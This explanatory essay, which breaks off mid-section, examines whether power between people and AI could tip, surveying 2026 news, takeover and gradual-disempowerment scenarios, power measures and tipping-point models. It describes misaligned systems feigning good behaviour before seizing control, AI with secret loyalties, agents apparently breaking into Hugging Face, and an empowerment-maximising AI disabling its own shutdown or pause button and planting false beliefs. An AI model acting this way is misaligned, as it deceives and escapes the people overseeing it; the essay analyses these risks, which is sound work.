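# Tipping points in the balance of power between people and AI

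## The question and the situation in 2026

The balance of power between people and AI systems is how much each decides what happens in a company, a government, an army or a whole economy. For most of the history of computing, the question of who held power hardly arose, because software carried out instructions and any resulting power belonged to the people who gave them. It arises now because companies build AI systems that choose their own steps towards a goal, and firms and governments hand those systems more and more of their work. Some researchers expect power over human affairs to pass to AI systems, either by force or through a long run of ordinary business decisions. Others find the prospect far-fetched.

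If the first group is right, would power tip at a moment that later historians could date, or would it shift gradually? And how would people living through the change know that the moment had come? In 2026 many people said publicly that it was near, but they seldom said what they would count as evidence.

### Agents, misalignment and two ways to lose power

An AI agent is a program that receives a goal, then works out and takes the steps towards it. *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* (Gray, 2026) calls agents "autonomous software systems". Most agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast quantities of text to predict what comes next, like the one behind ChatGPT. A plain chatbot only returns an answer, while an agent can also act through tools such as a web browser or a mail account. It reads the result of each step and picks the next one, until it finishes or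 somebody stops it. For example, Meta's assistant Muse can answer messages and make bookings once a user has connected it to email, calendar, bank accounts and cloud storage, according to Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати*, a Bulgarian summary of a New York Times column by Ezra Klein. Agents are relevant to the balance of power because, although the user chooses how much access to grant, the agent partly decides how to use it.

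Misalignment is the gap between what an AI system does or aims at and what people want from it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, so misalignment is also a matter of degree, and the paper applies the term to economies and states as well as to individual AI systems. The gap can open in AI systems because nobody writes a list of aims into a language model. Training adjusts a huge number of internal numbers until the model's behaviour scores well, and more than one set of aims could earn the same score. A model might give honest answers under test because it is honest everywhere, or only because honest answers scored well under test, and the test results would look identical. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026), Rob Bensinger says developers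 know what data they put in but have "very little ability to understand and control what AIs are after". Bensinger handles communications for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of catastrophe for years, so he is not a neutral source, but readers can accept his point about how little developers understand without sharing his forecast.

In a takeover, AI systems gain power in a way that disempowers humanity. In broad terms, most researchers have imagined misaligned systems that behave well while people can still correct them or shut them down. The systems then act abruptly to secure a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody can stop whoever holds it. To do this, they need aims that conflict with human ones, enough capability to win, and an opportunity to try. They could take over simply because people are in their way, without hating them. Kulveit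 and colleagues describe this scenario mainly to contrast it with their own.

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small replacements of people by AI, with no seizure of power at any stage. Kulveit and colleagues describe the end state as a humanity "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". An OpenAI employee, speaking at Harvard in a personal capacity, sketched how a society might get there in a lecture published as Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*. In the sketch, a company's AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital, all better than people can, even people with AI to help them. Human managers now only slow the firm down, so its owners have good reason to stop directing it. If the same happens across the economy, people lose control of commerce without any AI rebelling or any owner wanting that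 outcome. Every step is an act of delegation, the handing of a task or decision to an AI system, whether or not a person can still overrule it. Perfect alignment would remove the motive for a takeover, but Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because the problem comes from what competition rewards.

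### "Tipping point" in the public debate

Specialists had discussed these ideas for years before events in the summer of 2026 brought them to the general public. In July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of the month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on the petition and said that momentum for a pause had reached a "historic tipping point". The phrase referred to a shift in opinion about AI, not a change in how much AI systems decide.

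Opinion moved much further on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put his own estimate of the chance above 10% within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times counted more than 150 million views. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* recounts that within days the heads of rival laboratories had agreed it was time to slow down. Not everyone was persuaded. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. Some boosters of the technology saw a coordinated effort to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies, and Chinese officials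 spoke of fearmongering. The episode is decent evidence of what some people inside the laboratories believe, but thin evidence about where power lies, because people can sincerely forecast catastrophe while they are still in charge of everything.

TIME gave the phrase "tipping point" its widest circulation. On 9 September the magazine published the essay *AI Is at a Turning Point*, in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026) called recent cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI. Its cover story six days later, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo 2026), covered the industry's growing alarm and the struggle to turn warnings into action. Both pieces describe a change in how well people can control the systems they build. Mint's *Time Magazine's 'AI Tipping Point' cover sparks debate online* describes the cover story as an inquiry into whether AI development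 is nearing a point where people could struggle to control increasingly powerful systems, and says it includes several tests in which AI systems behaved unexpectedly. "Could struggle" is a weak condition for a shift in power, because people also struggle to control things that have no power over them, such as wildfires.

Mint also collected hostile reactions, including one from a reader who complained that TIME had already run a cover about AI doom three years earlier. The complaint deserves attention despite its tone, because an editor can announce a tipping point every three years without ever being wrong if nobody has said how to recognise one.

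Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, raised the same fear about control in November. He wrote on X that superintelligence, AI with abilities beyond those of any person, was arriving, and that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that yields better AI systems, which then do the next round. His post followed a claim by Levent Alpoge, an Anthropic mathematician, to have guided the company's model Claude to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reported that the proof had not been checked. Wang also based his warning on AI's near-mastery of coding and its cyber capabilities, and he refused to accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to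 TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the warning as one about a technological "point of no return", in the outlet's words rather than Wang's. In the remarks it quotes, Wang says that human choices will matter greatly over the next year, but he gives no sign by which anyone could tell that control had been lost.

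A second group of writers worried less about AI disobeying people than about people handing decisions to it. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*, published on 19 October, introduced a general audience to gradual disempowerment, starting with the digital assistants that technology companies now release almost daily. Klein's column, as summarized by Fakti.bg, describes a hypothetical bargain in which people get cheap energy, new medicines and an economy where machines do nearly everything, but lose their leading role in production, science and government. Klein thinks people are more likely to lose control slowly than in a single moment when machines turn on them. On 1 December, TIME returned to the subject with *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, in which Marshall (2026) wrote that the world is approaching a point where key decisions across society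 could pass from humans to machines.

The most concrete report of such a transfer had come from London in April. For *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) interviewed dozens of current and former officials, advisers, technologists and MPs about the use of language models in the British state. The models draft emails between officials and summarise ministers' briefings, and an act of parliament contains text written by one of them. Sources told Dunn that control was quietly being handed over. Most of them spoke anonymously, which makes the account hard to check, and drafting a clause is not the same as deciding what the law should be. Dunn's main worry is that power will pass to the American and Chinese companies that build the models, rather than to the models themselves, and that the companies' politics might be reflected in the advice ministers receive.

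None of this had been resolved by early December. In *AI supremacy* (The Korea Times, 4 December 2026), the venture capitalist Daniel Shin called AI a third centre of power beside governments and markets, and warned that assistance can quietly turn into authority. He asked whether people will govern algorithms or be governed by them, but offered no way to tell which had happened.

Claims about tipping points in 2026 concerned at least three different things: political support for a slowdown, people's ability to control AI systems, and the share of society's decisions that those systems make. These need not change together. A surge of support for a slowdown might be what preserves control, and a country could keep every AI system obedient while its citizens made fewer and fewer decisions. TIME put "tipping point" on its cover but didn't define it in the headline or the summary beneath it.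 Marshall wrote of a point but didn't say how to recognize it. The CBS News headline is about a process that is hard to stop and doesn't mention a point.

### A measure and a definition

Judging a claim that power has tipped requires a measure of power and a definition of tipping.

To measure the balance of power, we have to specify whose power we are tracking. The Harvard lecturer considers the objection that people do not control the world now, because power is scattered among billions of people and their institutions, and there is no "we" that decides what to do. The answer in Hyperdimensional is that people still have primacy collectively, because no other species seriously competes with them for control over resources. That seems right, but it shows only that human power can be added up in principle, not how to do it. Dunn's worry makes AI's side of the balance harder to measure too.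 If ministers come to depend on advice from a foreign company's model, and the company shapes that advice, power has moved from some people to others through an AI system, but a count of the tasks that AI performs would record this as a gain for AI.

Prosperity is not a reliable measure of people's power either. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people keep their wealth, or even grow richer, while their share of influence over the economy shrinks. Growth figures and household incomes could look excellent throughout. A useful measure must also account for the domain of each delegated task, so that an agent booking its owner's dentist appointment doesn't count as much as a model advising on interest rates.

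The second requirement is separate from the first, because even a perfect measure would not by itself show that anything had tipped. For example, two governments might each let AI decide a tenth of their planning applications today and four-fifths ten years from now. In the first, a minister has to approve each extension and could cancel the scheme in any year, and the old offices are ready to take the work back. In the second, the scheme begins to grow without anyone pushing it at around the halfway mark, because the experienced planners have left, few people train to replace them, and each year's vacancies go to the software as well. The two governments might have identical charts of AI's share of decisions. Both changes are large, but only the second government has tipped, because past a certain value the change sustained itself and carried the system into a different and lasting state.

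Neither requirement specifies which way power must shift. Power could also move back to people, and that shift could reinforce itself too, though public debate nearly always pictures power moving from people to machines. A bad enough failure might lead one government to return its planning decisions to human staff, and the newly trained planners would then make it easier for the next government to do the same. People also regained some control in 2026, when OpenAI twice paused parts of its training. Whether such reversals would remain easy after years of delegation is a separate question. The same measure and definition would have to apply to these gains as to any loss.

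## What power is and how its balance could be measured

"Power" can mean an agent's ability to bring about outcomes it wants ("power to") or its ability to determine what another agent does or can do ("power over"). A woman who learns to drive gains "power to" without anyone else losing anything. An employer who can fire her has "power over" her, even if he never uses it.

### Why AI could gain power without people losing any

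Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses this distinction to show that a simple argument relies on two meanings of "power". The argument is that AI systems will gain power, that whatever power one party gains another loses, and that people will therefore probably lose power. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and computers help with almost any goal. That reason concerns *power to*, which one agent can gain without others losing any. For example, a researcher who develops a cure for cancer may get rich, while patients gain healthy years to pursue their own plans. The claim that one party's gain is another's loss fits *power over* much better.

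Even having power over someone doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent, and the coach does it for their benefit. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales therefore treats power over others as disempowering only when it is illegitimate, although he mostly leaves open what makes it illegitimate.

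He then names three forms that human disempowerment could take:

- Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. For example, a system that runs a town's electricity might cut off any household that ignores its instructions. On one view, the town lives under domination as soon as the system could do this, even if it never does.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves. AI-run companies might outbid farmers for land and water until families could not afford food, though no machine had given anybody an order.
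- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Everyone might live comfortably while AI systems chose which sciences to fund and where cities should grow, and no vote or protest could change their choices.

The names are Bales's own, but he builds on older work. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl described "power over" as, roughly, getting people to do what they would not otherwise do. Hanna Pitkin and Peter Morriss wrote about "power to", and Philip Pettit argued that someone can dominate others without ever interfering with them. Writers on AI takeover had also worried about humanity losing its say over civilisation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the three-part division to Bales.

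AI systems that gained the power to do things, but not power over people, could still harm people through what they took or what they did with it. A system that acquires scarce resources leaves less for everyone else, and how much less depends on its goals. A trading system whose goal is to advise on one share purchase within the next minute needs very little, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, always has a use for more. AI systems might also seek power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this would require middling abilities, because a weak system could not control people and a very strong one might have no need to. The case for disempowerment is simplest if force works better than trade, though he allows that AI systems might also gain power over people through economic pressure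 and manipulation. He thinks the existing arguments for the strongest assumptions, such as that AI systems will have unlimited goals, are speculative, and he guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin and colleagues first ask what people want to keep doing, and only then ask about AI. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner didn't control winning, because she could not do it reliably. Control also includes the ability to change goals, so a job applicant who keeps failing has to be able to apply elsewhere, or to give up the search and retire early.

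To reach a goal, a person or group must repeatedly sense, decide and act. A thermostat measures the temperature of an office, determines whether the room is too cold and, if so, turns on the heating. The heating must also be powerful enough to cope with a blizzard, and if the system has several parts, they must work towards compatible goals. The person who chooses the temperature is in control, even though the thermostat carries out all three steps.

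People can have this kind of control without controlling AI directly. A delivery company gets its parcels delivered by setting routes and paying drivers bonuses for meeting targets, without steering the lorries itself. People could likewise get what they want from AI systems even if they cannot dictate everything those systems do, as long as the limits and incentives around them work.

People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. One example in Chin and colleagues' paper is a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The judges can no longer reliably tell what happened, but the programs that made the forgeries have gained no power over the court. A measure that gives people and AI shares adding up to 100% cannot record a loss for people that is nobody's gain, so researchers would also need to measure how much people can still do.

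The goal-setting half of the definition covers a case that "power to" misses. A recommendation system might shape its users' desires so thoroughly that they could satisfy all of them without having really chosen any. Bales mentions this possibility in a note and says it raises issues similar to those raised by disenfranchisement.

The definition's drawback is its breadth. Chin and colleagues accept that people can lose control, in their sense, to systems far below superintelligence, and that such losses have long been possible. They keep the idea usable by insisting that control is always relative to somebody and to some level of goal, so a company may lose control of its customer service but keep control of its strategy. But somebody losing control at some level is too common to show that power over human affairs has tipped.

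### Shares of resources and votes

The easiest way to measure the balance of power is to count who owns what. Bales gives a hard case for this method, in which people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People would own a tiny share of the total, yet they could still run a flourishing society on their own planet. Bales calls this disenfranchisement, because people would have no say in most of what civilisation did, but he grants that some would deny that it disempowers anyone. The disagreement is partly about which domain to measure. People would hold most of the power on Earth and hardly any in the galaxy, and a single share for both would hide this difference.

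Shares can mislead within one domain too, because a small holding may decide the outcome. Suppose a company needs 51 of its 100 votes to approve anything. Two founders hold 49 votes each, and an investment fund run by an AI system holds the other 2. The Banzhaf index, from voting theory, measures a voter's power by counting the winning combinations of voters that would lose if that voter left. It then divides that count by the total of these counts for all voters.

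Here four combinations win: the two founders together, either founder with the fund, and all three. Both members of each winning pair are critical, but nobody is critical when all three vote together, because any two would be enough. Each voter is critical in two of the six instances overall, so each has one third of the power, even though the AI system has only a fiftieth of the votes.

Suppose the second founder sells two votes to the first, so that the holdings are 51, 47 and 2. The first founder can now win any vote alone and is the only critical voter in every winning combination.

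| Votes held (first founder, second founder, AI-run fund) | Banzhaf power |
|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 50, 48, 2 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| 51, 47, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |

The two-point change in share has given the first founder all the power, and the AI system has lost its third of the power without selling any votes. The majority line is a threshold, a value at which the outcome changes in kind. It is not a tipping point, because the change does not sustain itself. If the first founder sold the two votes back, each party would again have a third of the power. The shift would tip only if something further sustained it, such as the first founder using her new majority to issue herself extra shares.

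The index has a weakness too, because it treats every combination of voters as equally likely. If the founders always voted together, the fund would have no influence, but its score would still be a third.

### Share of decisions

Counting decisions seems to measure power better than counting property does, but it can mislead. An office thermostat makes every decision about when to turn on the heating, so a simple count would give it all the power, even though the person who set the temperature decided the outcome and the thermostat only switches the heating on and off to reach it.

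Counting decisions can also overstate how much power people hold. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, imagines a future in which a council of officials and company executives directs AI development in the United States. By 2035, AI systems draft most of the council's proposals, their models evaluate the options, and security protocols set by the AI companies determine which information reaches the other members. If people still cast every vote, a count of decisions would put the human share at 100%, even though others had prepared the options and filtered the evidence for most of the members.

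To correct these errors, a measure has to record who sets the aims and the options, as well as who makes the final choice. Weighting decisions by importance would not correct either error.

### The ability to overrule

When people and AI systems would choose the same outcome, that outcome can't show which of them decided it. One measure of power is therefore who could overrule the other if they disagreed. By this measure, a thermostat has no power over people, because anyone can turn the dial. An AI system that could override people does have power, even if it has never had a reason to do so, which a record of past decisions would miss.

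Formal rights to overrule are hard to assess, because people may hold a right that they cannot use. In the 80,000 Hours scenario, the president proposes to block a merger between the two leading AI companies. Economic models produced for the council predict that the economy will collapse if she does, and the proposal fails even though she still has the legal authority to block the merger.

The conditions that Chin and colleagues set out for control help show when a right to overrule an AI system is real. A person has to notice that something is wrong, know what to do instead, and have the time and resources to do it. If the president's only economic forecasts come from the companies she wants to restrain, she fails the first condition. A good measure would therefore record how much time and what resources it would take to reverse a decision. Where the stakes are low enough, people could find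 out by occasionally reversing one.

Even a veto that people can use may give them little power. If a hospital switched off the software that schedules its operations and nobody on the staff could draw up a timetable, the managers would still have power over the software but little power to treat patients. Assessing an off switch therefore requires assessing what people could do after using it.

### The range of attainable goals

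Two groups of researchers have written formulas for power. In both, an agent is powerful to the extent that it could reach many different goals, whichever goals it actually has.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to know whether capable AI agents would tend to gather power. They describe the world as a set of states that an agent can move between, and a goal as a reward function, R, which gives each state a number for how desirable it is. Their measure of an agent's power in a state s is:

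POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from s onwards. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent had no choice about where it started. E is the average over a distribution of possible goals. The fraction at the front turns the total into something like an average reward per step, so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

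Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent at a dead end can only stay where it is, so its reward averages 1/2. An agent that can either stay for good or move permanently to one other state picks the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4. More options mean more power, but each additional option adds less than the last.

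Turner and colleagues proved that in many simplified worlds, including many where someone can shut the agent down, keeping options open is best for a perfect agent under most goals. They make no claim about when real AI systems might behave this way.

The formula's result depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal is to be at the dead end, then the dead end has the highest possible POWER. A monk in his cell would likewise score higher if the goals were mostly about prayer than if they were mostly about travel. The formula also describes a single agent in a fixed world, so it would need to be extended to show how an AI system's gain in power affected anyone else.

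Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham designed a measure for people instead. They want AI systems to use it as an objective, so that the systems try to increase human power without having to guess what any person wants. In its newest version, by Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the power of one person in a state s is:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ

C(g, s) is roughly the probability that the person would reach goal g from state s, with a reduction that grows the longer it takes. It allows for the person's mistakes and habits, and for what other people and the AI system do. The sum runs over all the goals the person might have, and the logarithm expresses the result in bits. Someone who can choose among k goals and be certain of reaching any of them has log₂ k bits of power, so two goals give one bit, eight give three, and each doubling adds one.

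The exponent ζ, which Heitzig and Potham suggest setting to 2, gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about. A choice between two certain outcomes scores 1² + 1² = 2, which is one bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes that each have a probability of one half if the right toss is chosen, scores 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which is zero bits. By this measure, someone who can choose only between those coin tosses has no more power than someone stuck with a single certain outcome.

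To combine the scores of a whole population, Heitzig and Potham use a second formula:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I(s))

This time the sum is over people, and a larger ξ penalises inequality more. With ξ at 1, two people with three bits each give a total of 2. If one has five bits and the other has one, the average is the same but the total falls to about 0.9. An AI system that followed this formula could not make up for taking away a person's last yes-or-no choice by giving more power to someone who already had at least one bit.

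The evidence that an AI system could use such a measure is still slight. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested an earlier version in a tiny simulated grid, where a locked door blocked a simulated person's path. Without being given the person's destination, the AI agent learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. That is encouraging, but the task was much simpler than scoring a country, and Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings.

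They also describe situations where the measure has uncomfortable results. An AI system might do research and share all its findings, only some of which people could understand. The score for human power would rise, but the AI system would gain even more power, so measuring the balance would also require calculating the AI system's range of goals. The system might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs helped them to coordinate. It might disable the button that destroys it, since it couldn't help anyone once destroyed, and might even disable its pause button if it judged itself very helpful. Human power could therefore rise on this measure while people lost the ability to overrule the AI system.

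The formula also gives all goals equal weight. A person who can watch any of 1,024 films has ten bits of power, while a person whose only choice is whether the country goes to war has only one bit. Restricting the list to goals within a stated domain, such as defence, avoids this absurd result, but someone then has to choose the domain and list its goals.

A deeper problem is that the formula takes the AI system's behaviour as given. People with a helpful system score highly even if it could stop helping tomorrow and nobody could make it resume. Pettit's idea of domination was meant to describe this kind of dependence on another's goodwill. A better way to measure the balance would be to choose a domain, list the goals people might have in it, and count how many they could still reach if the AI systems there worked against them. Nobody could calculate that exactly for a government or an economy,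 but this approach can distinguish an office that could run without its software from one that couldn't, even when both are running smoothly.

### When a few people rule through obedient AI

Suppose a dictator has a million AI systems that run the army, the police and the tax office and do exactly as he tells them. They make nearly all the state's decisions, but he holds the power because he can overrule any of them and nobody can overrule him.

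Bales's definitions lead to the same answer. He defines disenfranchisement as humans in general losing their influence over civilisation, and he counts even a single dictator's whims as human influence. The dictator dominates his subjects, but he is a human, not an AI. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, the population's power would collapse even though no AI system had pursued an aim of its own. Power would have shifted among people without changing the balance between people and AI.

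AI is still essential to such a shift, because rulers have always needed other people's help. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. Anyone with a project that large has to persuade the workforce that it is at least acceptable, but a leader with enough capable AI systems would not have to. Governments also depend on their citizens for work and taxes, and if AI companies supplied most of the revenue, rulers would have less reason to keep the public content. On this account, the people who choose the AI systems' goals end up with the power. 80,000 Hours says this outcome isn't certain, because competition between developers might put strong AI in many hands.

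From outside, a seizure of power by people could look just like one by AI. 80,000 Hours describes secret loyalties, in which a developer trains AI systems to behave normally while they serve a particular person or small group. If military systems with such a loyalty stopped obeying their generals, the generals might well conclude that the AI had seized power. To tell who had gained power, they would have to find out whether anyone could still call the systems off. If someone could, such as the head of the company that built them, that person would have carried out a coup, and if nobody could, power would have passed to AI.

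The dictator could also lose power in this second way. His AI systems tell him what is happening in the country, and he has dismissed the officials who might have checked the systems' reports or replaced the systems. The systems have obeyed every order so far. If they don't carry out an order and he has no other way to enforce it, he no longer rules through them. Making AI systems more obedient would help prevent that, but it would also make it easier for someone like him to take power from everyone else.

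## What makes a threshold a tipping point

Measuring a shift in power does not show whether the shift would continue on its own or how hard it would be to undo. Researchers have asked the same two questions about lakes, ice sheets and city neighbourhoods for decades, using the term "tipping point", though they disagree about what it means.

### From city streets to ice sheets

*What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?* (van Nes, Arani and colleagues, 2016) traces the metaphor to studies of American cities in the 1950s, where white residents left some neighbourhoods in a rush once enough Black families had moved in. Morton Grodzins described the pattern in 1957, and Thomas Schelling later modelled it.

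An imaginary street of ten white families illustrates the mechanism. One family moves away for a new job, and a Black family buys the house. Of the nine remaining white families, one will leave once it has one Black neighbour family, another once it has two, and so on up to nine. The first of them leaves and a second Black family moves in, which makes the next one leave, and this continues until all nine have gone. If the family with a threshold of two had a threshold of three instead, only one of the nine would leave, so a small change in one family's threshold can determine whether the street stays mostly white or becomes entirely Black.

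Mathematicians already had a theory of such sudden changes. In 1885 Henri Poincaré described bifurcations, in which a small change in conditions causes a qualitative change in a system's behavior. Ecologists took up similar ideas in the 1970s, when they found that some ecosystems can settle into either of two states. Van Nes and colleagues give the example of Veluwemeer, a shallow Dutch lake that stayed clear for years as nutrients flowed into it. Eventually the water became cloudy enough to deprive the underwater plants of light, and as the plants died, the water grew cloudier. The lake turned murky in the late 1960s, and recovery was very difficult.

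Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* made the phrase famous in 2000. Climate researchers then adopted it to warn of abrupt changes in the climate and to call for abrupt changes in policy. They used it in public talks and commentaries before it became established in scientific journals, as Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues recount in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2025). The term had a campaigning purpose in climate research from the start, as it does in much of the debate about AI.

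### Three definitions

Van Nes and colleagues want to keep a broad definition, in which a tipping point occurs wherever reinforcing feedback causes accelerating change that drives a system to a new state. They had found other scientists using narrower mathematical definitions that conflicted with one another, and they doubted that anyone could tell which definition fit a real financial crisis or dying forest.

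In *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship*, Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues (2018) examined 71 papers from across the sciences to find out what researchers meant by "tipping point". They identified 23 features in the definitions, many of them overlapping. From the eight most common, they derived four requirements: more than one stable state, abrupt change, feedback that drives the change, and limited reversibility. A feature's popularity is weak evidence that it belongs in a definition, but the review did show how loosely people used the term. None of the social science papers applied the mathematics of bifurcations.

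*Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, a 2026 synthesis by Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, requires three properties for a tipping point in the strict sense: reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence. A change doesn't qualify if any of the three is weak or absent.

They also define feedback more exactly, using a loop gain, g, which is the amount of further change that one unit of change causes each time round the loop. Suppose ten planners leave a city's planning office because software has taken over part of their work, and their departure makes the job less attractive to those who remain. If g is 0.5, five more leave, then two or three, and the total approaches 20. If g is 1.2, twelve more leave, then about fourteen, and the losses grow until something else stops them. The feedback is reinforcing in both cases, but the change sustains itself only in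 the second. Finding reinforcing feedback is therefore not enough to show that a system will tip.

| Definition | How abrupt must the change be? | How hard must it be to reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| van Nes and colleagues | It must accelerate | No requirement beyond reaching a new state |
| Milkoreit and colleagues | Abrupt, or out of proportion to its cause | Reversal must at least be limited |
| Abrams and colleagues | Abrupt for that system, even if it takes millennia | The system must not return by itself, though people may be able to restore it |

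The disagreement over abruptness matters for gradual disempowerment. An ice sheet may take thousands of years to collapse, but Abrams and colleagues still call the collapse abrupt because the ice took far longer to form. By the same reasoning, a transfer of power that took two generations could include a tipping point if it became self-sustaining at some stage. People living through it might never notice a sudden change.

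Whether a tipping point must be hard to reverse matters more when a change is short-lived. If half the companies in a country copied one another by putting AI systems in charge of hiring, then dropped the systems within a year, van Nes and colleagues could call the rush a tipping point, but Abrams and colleagues could not. Abrams and colleagues don't require a change to be permanent, though. They chose the word "persistence" partly because societies can undo changes in ways that ice sheets can't. Their scale runs from effectively irreversible changes, such as extinctions, to a switch of messaging platform that users could reverse if they coordinated.

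The three requirements are clear but still leave room for judgement. Abrams and colleagues say that the spread of smartphones doesn't qualify as a tipping point because it had feedback and lock-in but no sharp threshold. They accept electric cars, citing an S-shaped adoption curve as evidence of a threshold. But an S-curve only shows that growth was slow, then fast, then slow again, which can happen without any threshold. A similar curve for AI's share of decisions would be equally weak evidence.

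The definition of Abrams and colleagues is the most useful for studying the balance of power. A broader definition would include crazes that leave nobody with less power in the end, and one that required rapid change would exclude slow losses of power that nobody could stop.

### A model with two stable states

The standard textbook model of tipping has a single equation:

dx/dt = x − x³ + a

Let x be the balance of power in some domain, such as a city's planning decisions. It is negative when people decide most outcomes and positive when AI systems do. The left-hand side, dx/dt, is the rate at which x changes. The number a is the outside pressure to delegate, which may exist because software costs less than staff, for example.

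The first term on the right, x, is reinforcing feedback, because the further the balance leans to one side, the harder this term pushes it that way. The second, −x³, is stabilising feedback, which hardly matters near the middle but grows quickly towards the extremes, where it halts the change. The equation only illustrates how tipping works, and its numbers don't describe a real planning office.

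When a is 0, the balance stays constant if x is −1, 0 or 1. If x starts at 0.1, dx/dt is 0.1 − 0.001, or 0.099, so x rises toward 1. If x starts at −0.1, it falls toward −1. The values −1 and 1 are therefore stable states, while 0 is unstable. The basin of attraction of a stable state is the set of starting points from which the system ends up there. Here the basin of −1 contains every negative number, and the basin of 1 contains every positive number.

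As the pressure to delegate, a, rises slowly to 0.3, the human-led state moves only from −1 to −0.79. But the ridge also moves toward it, from 0 to −0.34, so the distance between them shrinks from 1 to about 0.45.

The human-led state and the ridge meet where the slope of x − x³, which is 1 − 3x², equals zero. On the human side, this happens at x = −1/√3, or about −0.577. The balance does not change at that point only if a = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Once a exceeds that value, the human-led state disappears and x rises to the only remaining stable state, on the AI side.

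The table shows the balance as the pressure rises from 0 to 0.4 and then falls, with enough time at each step for x to settle.

| Pressure to delegate, a | Where the balance x settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 |
| 0.4 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 |
| −0.4 | −1.16 |

Reducing the pressure a to 0.3, or even to 0, doesn't restore human control. The AI-led state disappears only when a falls below about −0.385, so conditions have to favour people about as strongly as they once favoured software. This need to push conditions back past the point where a shift began in order to undo it is called hysteresis. Hysteresis also means that current conditions alone don't determine who has power. With a at 0, the model can be at −1 or at 1, depending on its history, so two cities with the same software, prices and laws could have opposite balances of power.

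The founder's purchase of two votes involved no hysteresis, because selling them back undid the change at the same majority line.

In the model, crossing a tipping point need not settle the outcome at once. If a jumps from 0 to 0.4, x takes about 17 units of time to climb from −1 to 0, because it moves very slowly around −0.577, where the forces nearly cancel. By comparison, x recovers from most of a small disturbance near −1 within one unit. If a returns to 0 before x reaches 0, x slides back to −1, but if a returns later, x continues to 1. *Climate tipping is not instantaneous* (Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox, 2025) makes the same point about the climate, where the time spent beyond a critical threshold matters as well as the crossing. Milkoreit and colleagues write that passing a tipping point "inevitably" leads to a different state, which is too strong if conditions can still be reversed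 in time.

### Three routes to tipping

In a 2012 paper on the climate, Ashwin, Wieczorek, Vitolo and Cox distinguished three routes to tipping. Abrams and colleagues apply the same distinction to ecosystems and societies.

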